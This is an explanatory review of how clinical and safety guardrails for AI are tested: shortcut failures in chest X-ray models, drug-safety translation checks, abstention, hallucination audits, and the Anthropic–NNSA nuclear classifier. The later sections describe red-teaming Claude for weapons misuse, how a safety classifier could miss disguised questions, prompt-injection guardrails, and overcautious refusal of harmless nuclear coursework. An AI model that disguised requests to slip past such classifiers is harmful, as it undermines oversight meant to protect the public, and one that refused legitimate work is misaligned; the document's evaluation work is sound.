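In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) searched for failing groups using radiology reports and scanner records as well as images. They planted faults in chest X-ray models and checked how many of the ten most typical images in the best cluster belonged to the group the fault affected. When medical devices were the misleading feature, the average was 57% with images alone and 64% with scanner records added. The words that set the cluster apart included "tube" and "line", which name the kind of device that misled the model.

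In another test, the planted fault affected X-rays taken from the front, and the distinctive word was "portable". To see the connection, a reader has to know that portable machines usually take frontal views. The test also showed that the methods struggle with small groups. The faulty group made up 20% of the test images, yet more than half of the runs that used scanner records alone found no valid cluster. All versions improved when Liu and colleagues raised the share to 30%, but many real groups are far smaller.

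In real use, nobody knows in advance which groups a method should find. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 X-rays. The method divided the test images into 15 groups, and the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. Grouping by recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and type of view, gave a narrower range of 80% to 94%. In a group associated with heavier men, the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

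These differences arise partly because the method groups images using the model's own scores, so a group that the model mostly classified as healthy will contain many missed cases. The group descriptions can also mislead. The model detected 47% of enlarged hearts among all morbidly obese patients, the same as overall, so "heavier men" may include many patients on whom the model does no worse than usual. A hospital should test that description before using it as a warning rule.

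Bissoto and colleagues could not explain some groups. In one, the model called almost every heart enlarged, and none of the recorded characteristics explained why. They recommend that an expert look through the images in such a group for something missing from the records. If the expert finds nothing, the hospital can still send these cases to a specialist.

Embeddings may also leave out the cause of a failure. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, of the imaging company AZmed, note in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) that training encourages networks to ignore differences in how an image was taken. They grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail instead of by embeddings. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes almost twice as much. When they pooled all groups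 of fewer than ten images, models often did worse on the pool, though sometimes better. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the results, so a radiologist has little to act on.

### What to do with a weak group

Bissoto and colleagues explain that the right repair depends on the cause of the failure. If the group differs in something relevant to the disease, such as age or weight, developers can adjust how the model's scores translate into risk for those patients. If the type of X-ray distorts the image, as when X-rays passing through the patient from front to back make the heart look larger, a clinician can order a different type. If the model relies on a misleading object in the image, developers can retrain it. In the meantime, the system can escalate every case in the group to a specialist.

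Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model after finding many pacemakers in a group on which it performed poorly. Accuracy on pacemaker images, averaged over patients with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test contained only 200 images, from the same collection as the training data, so this is weak evidence that retraining would help elsewhere.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, which has the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. Suppose that 75% of the training patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. A model that used only the drain would give scores of 0.75 and 0.25, or odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. Dividing each patient's odds by the odds for their group gives 1 to 1, so both patients score 0.5 and only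 evidence from the rest of the image can separate them.

They tested this on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer: collapsed lungs without drains, and drains without collapsed lungs. The AUC rose from 0.23, much worse than guessing, to 0.73. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases where the shortcut gives the right answer, which is probably an acceptable loss in a system meant to find untreated patients. However, the system needs to be told whether each patient has a drain. The test sets were also small, with only 100 images each.

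Better training data can also help. For the final version of their model, Rueckel and colleagues had people mark the edge of the collapsed lung in every positive training image, so that the model learned where the disease was. The AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.831 for patients without tubes and from 0.767 to 0.892 for those with tubes, shrinking the gap between the groups by almost two-thirds. The researchers also added images from more hospitals at the same time, so the markings may not explain the whole improvement. They hope marking the disease will also suppress shortcuts nobody has identified.

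### Whether the repair works at other hospitals

Early claims of success were based on small tests. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reported similar performance on X-rays with and without chest tubes, but its test set had only 39 collapsed lungs without tubes.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. A clinician warned an AI coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The training images had no drain labels, so the agent proposed building a drain detector to label them, and the clinician agreed. The agent then balanced the training images across the four combinations of drain and disease, and trained the model to discard information about drains.

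The AUC for patients without drains improved in all five test collections. The table compares three of them with the Munich result.

| Test images | Study | AUC without drains, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | Zhao and colleagues | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | Zhao and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya, Japan | Zhao and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.898 |
| Munich, Germany | Rueckel and colleagues | 0.601 | 0.831 |

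SIIM-ACR is not an independent test because its images come from the same collection as the training data, and the Munich hospital supplied about 3% of the training images for the final model tested there. VinDr-CXR and Nagoya are better evidence that a repair can work at new hospitals. However, software rather than a radiologist supplied the drain labels, so some patients may be in the wrong group.

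The repaired model still has clear limits. According to the user guide that the agent wrote, the model detects 68% of collapsed lungs in patients without drains at the default threshold. The agent acknowledged in the guide that a miss is more harmful than a false alarm, yet this threshold favours avoiding false alarms. The agent also wrote that nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain, among whom it detects 55%. Excluding these patients is reasonable because their doctors already know about the condition, but a person or program has to check for a drain before anyone relies on the model's answer. Three of the six clinicians who tried the coding agent said that models developed this way needed extensive outside testing before use.

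### Monitoring after release

A model that passes its tests can get worse when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* compares this with antibiotic resistance. Doctors do not assume that drugs that work in one hospital will work in another, and the paper argues that each hospital should likewise test an AI model on its own images.

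Many products reach hospitals without the information needed to find the patient groups they fail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 19% of approved devices reported on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites another study that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

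Hospitals often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm to monitor AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Even large centres are still developing their methods. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into practice since 2019 but increased its monitoring only recently, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, found few published accounts of practical experience to draw on.

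*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a more systematic approach. Each model first runs without showing its answers to clinicians. Once the model is in use, the platform records every input and output, and clinicians can mark an answer as wrong, correct it or report a poor image. The platform tracks performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how the image was taken. It does not list chest drains, so a hospital would have to know about the problem and add them.

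Clustering could help find groups missing from such a list. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, removed the correct labels from Domino's calculation so that it could sort new images before anyone had checked them. In a collection of skin lesion images, this version found a group of 738 on which the model was only 5% accurate. Measuring that accuracy still required correct labels, which an expert would have to provide in a working hospital.

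Monitoring becomes harder if no radiologist reads the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI issue "normal" reports by itself in the UK, which would end the usual audits of disagreements between readers. The paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. A random sample can easily miss rare errors, so radiologists could also re-read the X-rays of patients who needed a chest drain soon after a "normal" report.

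## Checks on names, terms and unusual documents in drug-safety reports

Parts of a sentence written by a language model can be easy to check, even though nobody can list every sentence it might write. For example, if a translation mentions a drug, the original should mention it too. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes three guardrails, built with the drug company GSK, for a model that translates reports of suspected side effects. They detect documents that are not such reports, compare drug names and medical terms between the original and the translation, and mark passages where the model was uncertain.

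### Translating reports of side effects

Clinical trials cannot reveal every side effect of a drug, so companies and regulators keep collecting reports after it goes on sale. Specialists in this work, known as pharmacovigilance, search the reports for signs of new dangers. If the translation of a report names the wrong drug, it can raise a false alarm about one product and hide a problem with another.

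GSK's database holds more than 4 million reports. The team trained a model on 131,037 of them, in Japanese, Spanish, French and German, each paired with an English version written by a contractor. They then tested it on Japanese reports, which combine free text with coded fields such as the patient's age and the suspected drug.

Drug-safety experts reviewed 210 of the translations. The sample favoured serious cases and was split evenly between vaccines, general medicines and specialised products such as cancer drugs. Two experts fluent in both languages checked the contractor's English versions. Two more then compared each of the model's translations with the checked version, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They judged only 35% of the model's translations clinically accurate. About 60% contained a wrong drug name or other incorrect drug information, and between 66% and 71% had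 a wrong or missing side effect or outcome (the preprint's text and table differ). In an earlier pilot, experts had found 16 of 20 translations acceptable overall, though "acceptable" may be a looser standard than "clinically accurate".

The model was small enough to run on the team's own servers, and current models would probably do better. Even so, a drug-safety department needs some assurance that the worst errors will not get through. Hakim and colleagues call invented drug names "never events", a hospital term for serious mistakes that proper safeguards should always prevent.

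The following invented report shows what each guardrail can catch. A Japanese doctor writes that a woman had taken metformin for years to treat diabetes and then started amoxicillin for a chest infection. Two days later she developed a rash. The doctor stopped the amoxicillin and the rash cleared. The model translates everything correctly except for one word, writing in English that the doctor stopped the metformin instead of the amoxicillin.

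### Rejecting documents that are not reports

The first guardrail runs before the translation. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, and the guardrail averages these to give the whole document a single position. It then measures the distance to the nearest reports from the training data. For a document at position x and a stored report at position y:

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

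In a two-dimensional example, the report about the rash might be at (0.6, 0.5) and the nearest stored report at (0.3, 0.1), a distance of 0.5. An encyclopaedia article at (2.1, 2.5) would be 3.0 away from the same stored report. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail accepts the report and stops the article.

To test this, Hakim and colleagues mixed in 25 documents that did not belong: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, seven fake case reports, two unrelated Japanese texts and two texts in other languages. The AUC was 0.80, so if one genuine report and one document that did not belong were picked at random, the genuine report would look stranger about one time in five.

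A greater danger is that the guardrail will stop a genuine report because it describes something new. A reaction that nobody has reported before may be far from every stored example, yet drug-safety staff are looking for such reactions. The system can be designed either to discard a distant document or to flag it for review, and flagging is much safer. The test did not measure how the guardrail handles genuine reports of rare reactions. The guardrail also cannot catch errors in documents that look familiar, so the report about the rash goes on to the translation step. Guérin and colleagues found the same problem with photographs.

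*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that uses a similar method to reject questions outside its subject. The assistant retrieves passages from technical standards and answers from them. It scores how closely the question matches each passage, using the angle between their embeddings, and rejects the question if the average score is below 0.3. It later compares the answer with the same passages and rejects the answer if the average score is below 0.5.

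Averaging the passages' scores can cause false positives. If three passages score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04, the average is 0.28 and the system rejects the question, even though the first passage may contain the answer. Testers of the first version reported needless rejections, and they saw an improvement after the developers changed how the system retrieves passages and rewrote its instructions. But the system still let through answers that were no use to the engineers, and testers gave 15% of the third version's answers the lowest rating.

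### Comparing drug names and side-effect terms

The second guardrail compares the original with the translation. It searches both texts for drugs listed in GSK's in-house dictionary and for side effects listed in MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary with about 28,000 preferred terms. The drug dictionary links brand names to generic names, so a translation that uses one for the other can still match. If S is the set of terms found in the source and T the set found in the translation, the guardrail computes:

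mismatches = (terms in S but not in T) + (terms in T but not in S)

If there is any mismatch, the system takes the case out of normal processing for correction by a person or another program. Here are four possible errors in the translation of the invented report:

| Error in the translation | Only in the source | Only in the translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ampicillin" replaces "amoxicillin" throughout | amoxicillin | ampicillin | stopped |
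| The doctor stopped the metformin | none | none | passes |
| "Amoxicillin" appears once correctly and once as "amoxicilin" | none | none | passes |
| The patient had no rash | none | none | passes |

The invented report contains the second error. Metformin is a real drug and the source mentions it, so the two sets are identical. Yet the error changes the conclusion, because a reaction that clears after a patient stops a drug is evidence that the drug caused it. Hakim and colleagues list misreading this kind of evidence as another never event, but their guardrail does not yet cover it. Reviewers found errors about stopping or restarting a drug in 6% of the translations.

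In 20 randomly chosen cases, the guardrail caught every invented drug name the reviewers had identified. But the test was small, and even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, a guardrail that missed one in seven would have had about a 5% chance of catching them all. The guardrail missed some misspelled names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same translation. It could miss a made-up word that resembles no real drug in the same way, because the word would not be in the dictionary.

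Side effects are harder to match than drugs because people describe them in everyday words. When the team ran the comparison on the contractor's translations, many had a high proportion of unmatched side effects. Some of those translations were faulty, but a rule that stopped every case with an unmatched side effect would probably send staff many good translations. A language model could assign the standard terms instead, though it would add its own errors. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026) cites a system that chooses the right MedDRA term 87% to 90% of the time.

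Current models still confuse one drug in a report with another. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, gave models 50 US reports that each listed between two and 11 drugs, and asked which drug was the main suspect. Three clinical pharmacy experts provided the reference labels (kappa 0.75). In the 45 cases the experts could judge, 87% to 92% of the choices made by versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were drugs the experts also suspected. The test was lenient because the experts had named more than one suspect in 28 of the cases, and any of them counted as correct. The wrong choices were other drugs listed in the report, so a vocabulary check would have passed them all.

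Broader sets of rules have the same limitation. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested five rule-based checks on clinical advice from language models. The checks covered problems such as missing information and actions the model had no authority to take. An emergency physician reviewed 30 outputs that had passed and rated five as potentially harmful. All five involved faulty clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, which the rules were not designed to catch. With one reviewer and 30 outputs, the true rate could be from 7% to 34%.

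### Marking uncertain passages

The third guardrail uses the model's own probabilities. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The guardrail measures how widely these probabilities are spread, a quantity known as entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose that after "the doctor stopped the", the model gives "metformin" a probability of 0.97, "amoxicillin" 0.02 and some other word 0.01. Using base-2 logarithms, the entropy is only 0.22. Earlier in the report, the model might have split its probability between "rash" (0.40), "eruption" (0.35) and "hives" (0.25), for an entropy of 1.56. The guardrail highlights the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy in each translation, with stronger colours for the top 5% and top 1%. It would therefore highlight "rash", which is correct, and leave the error, "metformin", unmarked, as the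 other two guardrails did.

This may be a common problem. Hakim and colleagues averaged the entropy over each translation and found that clinically accurate translations tended to have higher entropy than inaccurate ones, the opposite of what a warning signal should show. They suggest the model may be overconfident in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Another possible reason is that entropy also rises when there are several good ways to say the same thing. The team illustrated the highlighting with a single translation but did not measure how often the marked words were wrong. Because the guardrail always marks the highest-entropy tenth of a translation, it gives a good translation as many marks as a bad one of the same length.

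### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system can also use an uncertainty score to pass its least certain cases to a person instead of answering them, which is called abstention or selective prediction. Two medical imaging studies from 2026 show how the error rate falls among the cases the system answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a model on 1,000 brain scans. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* includes a test on images of the digestive tract with a different resolution from the training images.

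| Test | Cases sent to people | Errors among the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | none | 3.4% |
| Brain scans | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Digestive tract, new resolution | none | 31.7% |
| Digestive tract, new resolution | 75% | 14.8% |

For the brain scans, abstention was efficient. The model withheld 18 cases and was wrong on 12 of them, so a doctor who reviewed them would find an error in two out of three. But the model made 34 errors in total, and the other 22 were among the answers the system still gave, which nobody would have a particular reason to check.

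The threshold for abstaining trades off missed errors against unnecessary reviews. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets it using separate questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the answers the model would give and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this limit below a target. If the target is 5%, a threshold that gives 100 answers without an error is acceptable, because the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3%. With only 50 such answers, the limit is 6%, which is too high. The guarantee applies only if later questions come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

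Language models also need a suitable confidence score, and according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), researchers have not agreed on how to derive one from the probabilities of a whole passage. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), a study of which medicines older patients could stop taking, tried two alternatives with GPT-4o. One was to ask the model how confident it was. The other was to ask the same question five times and take a vote weighted by confidence. Repeating the question can reveal that a model is guessing, but it cannot expose a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

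Models may also need an explicit option to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that even highly accurate models often answered medical multiple-choice questions when uncertain. Adding "abstain" as a choice helped much more than using a larger model or more elaborate instructions.

The number of cases that go to clinicians depends heavily on the model. Wu and colleagues tested a system with five models. When the system could hand doubtful cases to a clinician, at most 6% of the outputs that reached users broke a safety rule, whichever model it used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 99% of outputs went straight to the user. With the much smaller Qwen 7B, fewer than half did, so clinicians would have had to handle most cases themselves.

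### Confident answers about unfamiliar cases

Abstention works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, and this is least reliable for new kinds of input. When the digestive-tract images in the test resembled those in training, the model made no errors on the quarter it was most confident about. When the resolution changed, it got 15% of the quarter it was most confident about wrong. A clinic that trusted those answers would have missed 39% of the abnormalities in that group.

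A related problem is that language models often judge the risk of recent or little-known drugs instead of declining to. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about the risk of liver damage from 47 drugs. For the 25 drugs that were recent or little known, the models declined to judge the risk only 8% to 49% of the time when answering from memory. A new drug may have few reports of liver damage because few people have taken it, so a model that treats missing reports as evidence of safety can be dangerously wrong.

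All five models also gave confident, low-risk answers about some older drugs that reference databases link to liver damage. Not all of these answers were bad advice. Two experts reviewed 24 low-risk answers given from memory. One objected to none and the other to three. In one of the three, the low-risk category was defensible, but the model had given a risk score of zero with high confidence. The expert thought the model should have abstained in the other two, which concerned bupivacaine, an anaesthetic with rare reports of liver injury.

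Shi and colleagues also tested a guardrail that does not rely on the model's confidence. A separate program searched a medical database for published evidence that each drug had harmed the liver, and gave the model what it found. If it found no direct evidence, the instructions required the model to abstain or express uncertainty. All five models then abstained on all 38 drugs without such evidence. When answering from memory, they had abstained 5% to 33% of the time. With the guardrail, they still answered about the nine drugs with direct evidence, although one model, Qwen3.6-35B, usually described the risk as uncertain.

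This makes the search, rather than the model, the weak point. A later check found direct evidence for five drugs that the program had missed, so it had identified only nine of 14. For those five, the guardrail made the models abstain even though published evidence was available. In drug safety, an unnecessary abstention is usually better than false reassurance, provided that somebody follows up the unanswered question.

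### Sorting errors by the harm they could cause

Vocabulary checks target errors that a program can recognise, which may not be the ones that most endanger patients. To find the more dangerous errors, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, asked 50 doctors to label errors in summaries of consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each summary with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

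The doctors labelled 12,999 sentences in 450 summaries, most of them written by GPT-4. They found unsupported statements, or hallucinations, in 191 sentences, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | states something that is not in the transcript | 43% |
| Negation | contradicts a relevant fact | 30% |
| Contextual | mixes up unrelated topics | 17% |
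| Causality | gives a cause that nobody stated | 10% |

A vocabulary check could catch some fabrications but would miss most negations, because "has a rash" and "has no rash" contain the same medical term. Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most worrying type of error. Many were in the treatment plan, where a reader who wasn't at the consultation could not tell which version was true.

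Only 1.5% of sentences contained a hallucination, but each summary has about 29 sentences, and there was nearly one major hallucination for every five summaries (84 in total). Omissions were more common, with 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts left out of the summaries. The doctors rated 17% of these omissions as major, compared with 44% of hallucinations. That still makes 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations, and a guardrail that checks only what the model wrote would miss all of them.

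The labels helped the team improve the system before anyone used it. One change to the instructions, tested on 25 consultations, cut major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another change, having the model list the facts before writing the summary, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The best results are encouraging but come from small tests on mock consultations, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the original instructions. Summaries that clinicians wrote for comparison contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

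## The nuclear-weapons classifier built by Anthropic and a US agency

Nuclear-weapons specialists often cannot tell programmers exactly which errors worry them, as GSK's drug-safety experts could, because the reason a question is dangerous may be secret. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, announced a guardrail built under this restriction, a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile.

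### A year of secret testing

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, looking for ways people could misuse it to develop weapons, and the programme later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

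After a year of testing, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they turned it into the classifier. The list may leave out some useful signs because naming them would reveal a secret.

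Harmful conversations about nuclear technology are hard to tell from harmless ones because reactors and weapons depend on the same physics. An overcautious system could refuse to help a nuclear engineering student with coursework, and a lax one could help someone build a bomb.

### Why the test prompts were synthetic

Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are artificial examples written for the test. The most direct test would have been to run it on real conversations and have weapons experts mark its answers, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified.

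NNSA supplied sample prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether each verdict matched the intended label. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This let government experts check the classifier without reading any user's messages.

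The method can make a classifier look better than it is. Prompts generated from the same samples may resemble one another more than real conversations do. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention a set held back for a final test. If Anthropic calculated the final score on the same prompts it used to refine the classifier, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

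### What the published figures imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but these figures are enough for an estimate. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning:

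0.038 = 0.052 × share, so share ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. If there were 300 in total, about 220 were concerning, and the classifier missed about 11 of those. Only about 80 were harmless, so by the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could be as high as roughly 4%. The limit would be higher if the prompts were variations on a few themes. With the family size and correlation in Kaur's example, 80 prompts would provide as much information as 24 independent ones, and the limit would be about 12%. Eleven misses among 220 concerning prompts are consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%.

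The overall accuracy of 96.2% applies only to this mixture of prompts. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on the same test. Very few conversations in real traffic concern weapons, so a classifier could be right almost every time there without flagging anything.

Axios initially reported the 5.2% as the share of harmless conversations that the classifier labelled harmful, but later corrected the story. Wrongly flagging harmless conversations is very different in practice from missing harmful ones. At a rate of 5.2%, it would produce 52,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

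### Why most flags could be false

Even a much lower false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose Anthropic screens a million conversations and one in 10,000 is concerning (an invented figure, since the real one is unknown). The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations. If it also flagged 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, it would produce 9,999 false flags, so about 99% of flags would be false.

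The general formula, where d is the detection rate, b the share of conversations that are concerning and f the false-positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

| False-positive rate | Correct flags per million conversations | False flags per million | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95 | 29,997 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
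| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

A test with no false positives among 80 harmless prompts is compatible with every row of this table. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 32,000 harmless prompts with no false positives.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, there are about 105 false flags for each correct one. That is easy to justify if a flag only triggers another automatic check, but much harder if it closes someone's account.

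### What happened in use

Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic but did not say what percentage. If the classifier screened one conversation in ten, it would catch fewer than 10% of concerning conversations. But a person working on a weapon would probably have many concerning conversations. If they had 20, the classifier would have an 86% chance of flagging at least one, assuming that Anthropic picks conversations at random and that the classifier's errors are independent.

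Real conversations were more varied than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. The test prompts had not covered this distribution shift.

A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these errors. It reviews several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these were about current events. If such a step cleared 99% of the false flags in the example with a 1% false-positive rate and kept all the correct ones, about 100 false flags and 95 correct ones would remain, few enough for people to review. However, the second step cannot recover a dangerous conversation that the classifier never flagged, and it could wrongly clear one that resembles the harmless conversations around it. Anthropic has not published how often either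 mistake happens.

The best evidence that the classifier detects concerning prompts outside the original test comes from Anthropic's own red-teamers. The classifier flagged the deliberately concerning prompts they sent as part of their routine work. They did not know it was running, so they could not have written the prompts to suit it. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent, and prompts written to be concerning may be more obvious than a real user's. People who want to avoid detection can also disguise their questions, so a test with plainly worded prompts may overstate how much real misuse the classifier catches.

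Measuring real misses directly would take an enormous amount of work. In the example above, the classifier misses about five concerning conversations per million, so reviewers would have to read almost 200,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find one. Unannounced tests take much less work, and they would be more convincing if NNSA specialists wrote the prompts.

### Whether Claude has nuclear secrets to reveal

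Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute with a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

The published results show that the classifier can recognise a concerning question, but not that Claude could give a dangerous answer, so they do not resolve this objection. NNSA's red-teaming results might resolve it, but they are not public.

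Her argument also implies a limit to the red-teaming. If Claude lacked the secrets, a line of questioning that drew nothing dangerous from it might still work on a model with more information, so the testing could not show that NNSA had found every line of questioning that matters. The experts' knowledge partly makes up for this, because someone who knows what a weapons programme needs can list dangerous questions even if the model answers them badly.

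The classifier can reasonably be defended even if Khlaaf is right about Claude's training data. Anthropic says it is concerned that models are becoming more capable, and it is sensible to build and test a guardrail before it is needed. A flag can also identify someone trying to develop a weapon, whatever answer they receive. But these are reasons for precaution, and Anthropic has not shown that the classifier has prevented any harm.

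### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic says it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. NNSA does the testing, and Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect sensitive information, NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so even Anthropic has an incomplete picture of what the testers found. For biological weapons, by contrast, the same card describes individual tests, with scores and the thresholds that would cause concern.

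The nuclear section of that card contains no new results for the classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chemical and biological evaluations in its table of contents but no nuclear ones. NNSA may still have tested the model, since its earlier tests had never been published in detail.

In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. An NNSA spokesperson quoted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. Anthropic can run the existing classifier without the agency, but updating it would be harder because the experts who know which new questions are dangerous work for the government. Other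 AI companies would face the same difficulty if they adopted the approach, which Anthropic planned to share through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

### Synthetic training, real tests

Guardrails trained on synthetic prompts vary in how well they work on real ones. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested two such guardrails at JPMorgan Chase. One protects a search tool for financial reports against prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the system's instructions. The other detects off-topic questions to a chatbot about cash management. The bank had plenty of harmless queries from real users but few violations, so the researchers generated examples of violations.

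They used three language models. The first wrote synthetic violations. The second received a real query and a synthetic one, guessed which was synthetic and explained why. The third used those explanations to rewrite the first model's instructions to make the next batch look more realistic. The cycle repeated until further changes helped little or it reached a set limit.

This procedure risks shortcut learning. All the real queries in the training data were harmless and all the synthetic ones were violations, so a guardrail could learn to recognise artificial writing instead of violations, much as the X-ray model learned to recognise chest drains. Similarly, when the researchers let the second model's instructions change as well during development, it drifted from judging which query was synthetic to judging which was harmful, so they kept its instructions fixed.

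Lakara and colleagues could check for such problems because they tested the finished guardrails only on real queries that people had labelled. The table compares each guardrail with a rule that never flags anything.

| Guardrail | Harmless test queries | Violations | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 467 | 114 | 95% | 80% | 0.92 |
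| Off-topic questions | 154 | 46 | 76% | 77% | 0.66 |

The off-topic guardrail was slightly less accurate than a rule that never flags anything. Macro F1 is more informative than accuracy because it weights harmless queries and violations equally. For each group, it combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that were correct. A perfect guardrail scores 1, and one that never flags anything scores about 0.44 on the off-topic test.

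Based on the two scores, the off-topic guardrail must have caught about 22 of the 46 violations and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 harmless queries. It therefore missed about half the violations, and about half its flags were false. It still did better than GPT-5.2, a much larger model following written instructions, which had a macro F1 of 0.45.

The realism of the synthetic data made a large difference. When the researchers trained the off-topic guardrail on violations generated in a single pass, without the cycle of criticism and rewriting, its macro F1 was also 0.45. For prompt injection, the simpler method still achieved 0.86. One likely reason is that attempts to override instructions have recognisable features, while questions can be off-topic in a great many ways.

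Lakara and colleagues warn that synthetic data may not capture the variety of real queries, especially in new situations, and suggest escalating ambiguous cases to a larger model or a person. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure of 94.8%, because it comes entirely from synthetic prompts.

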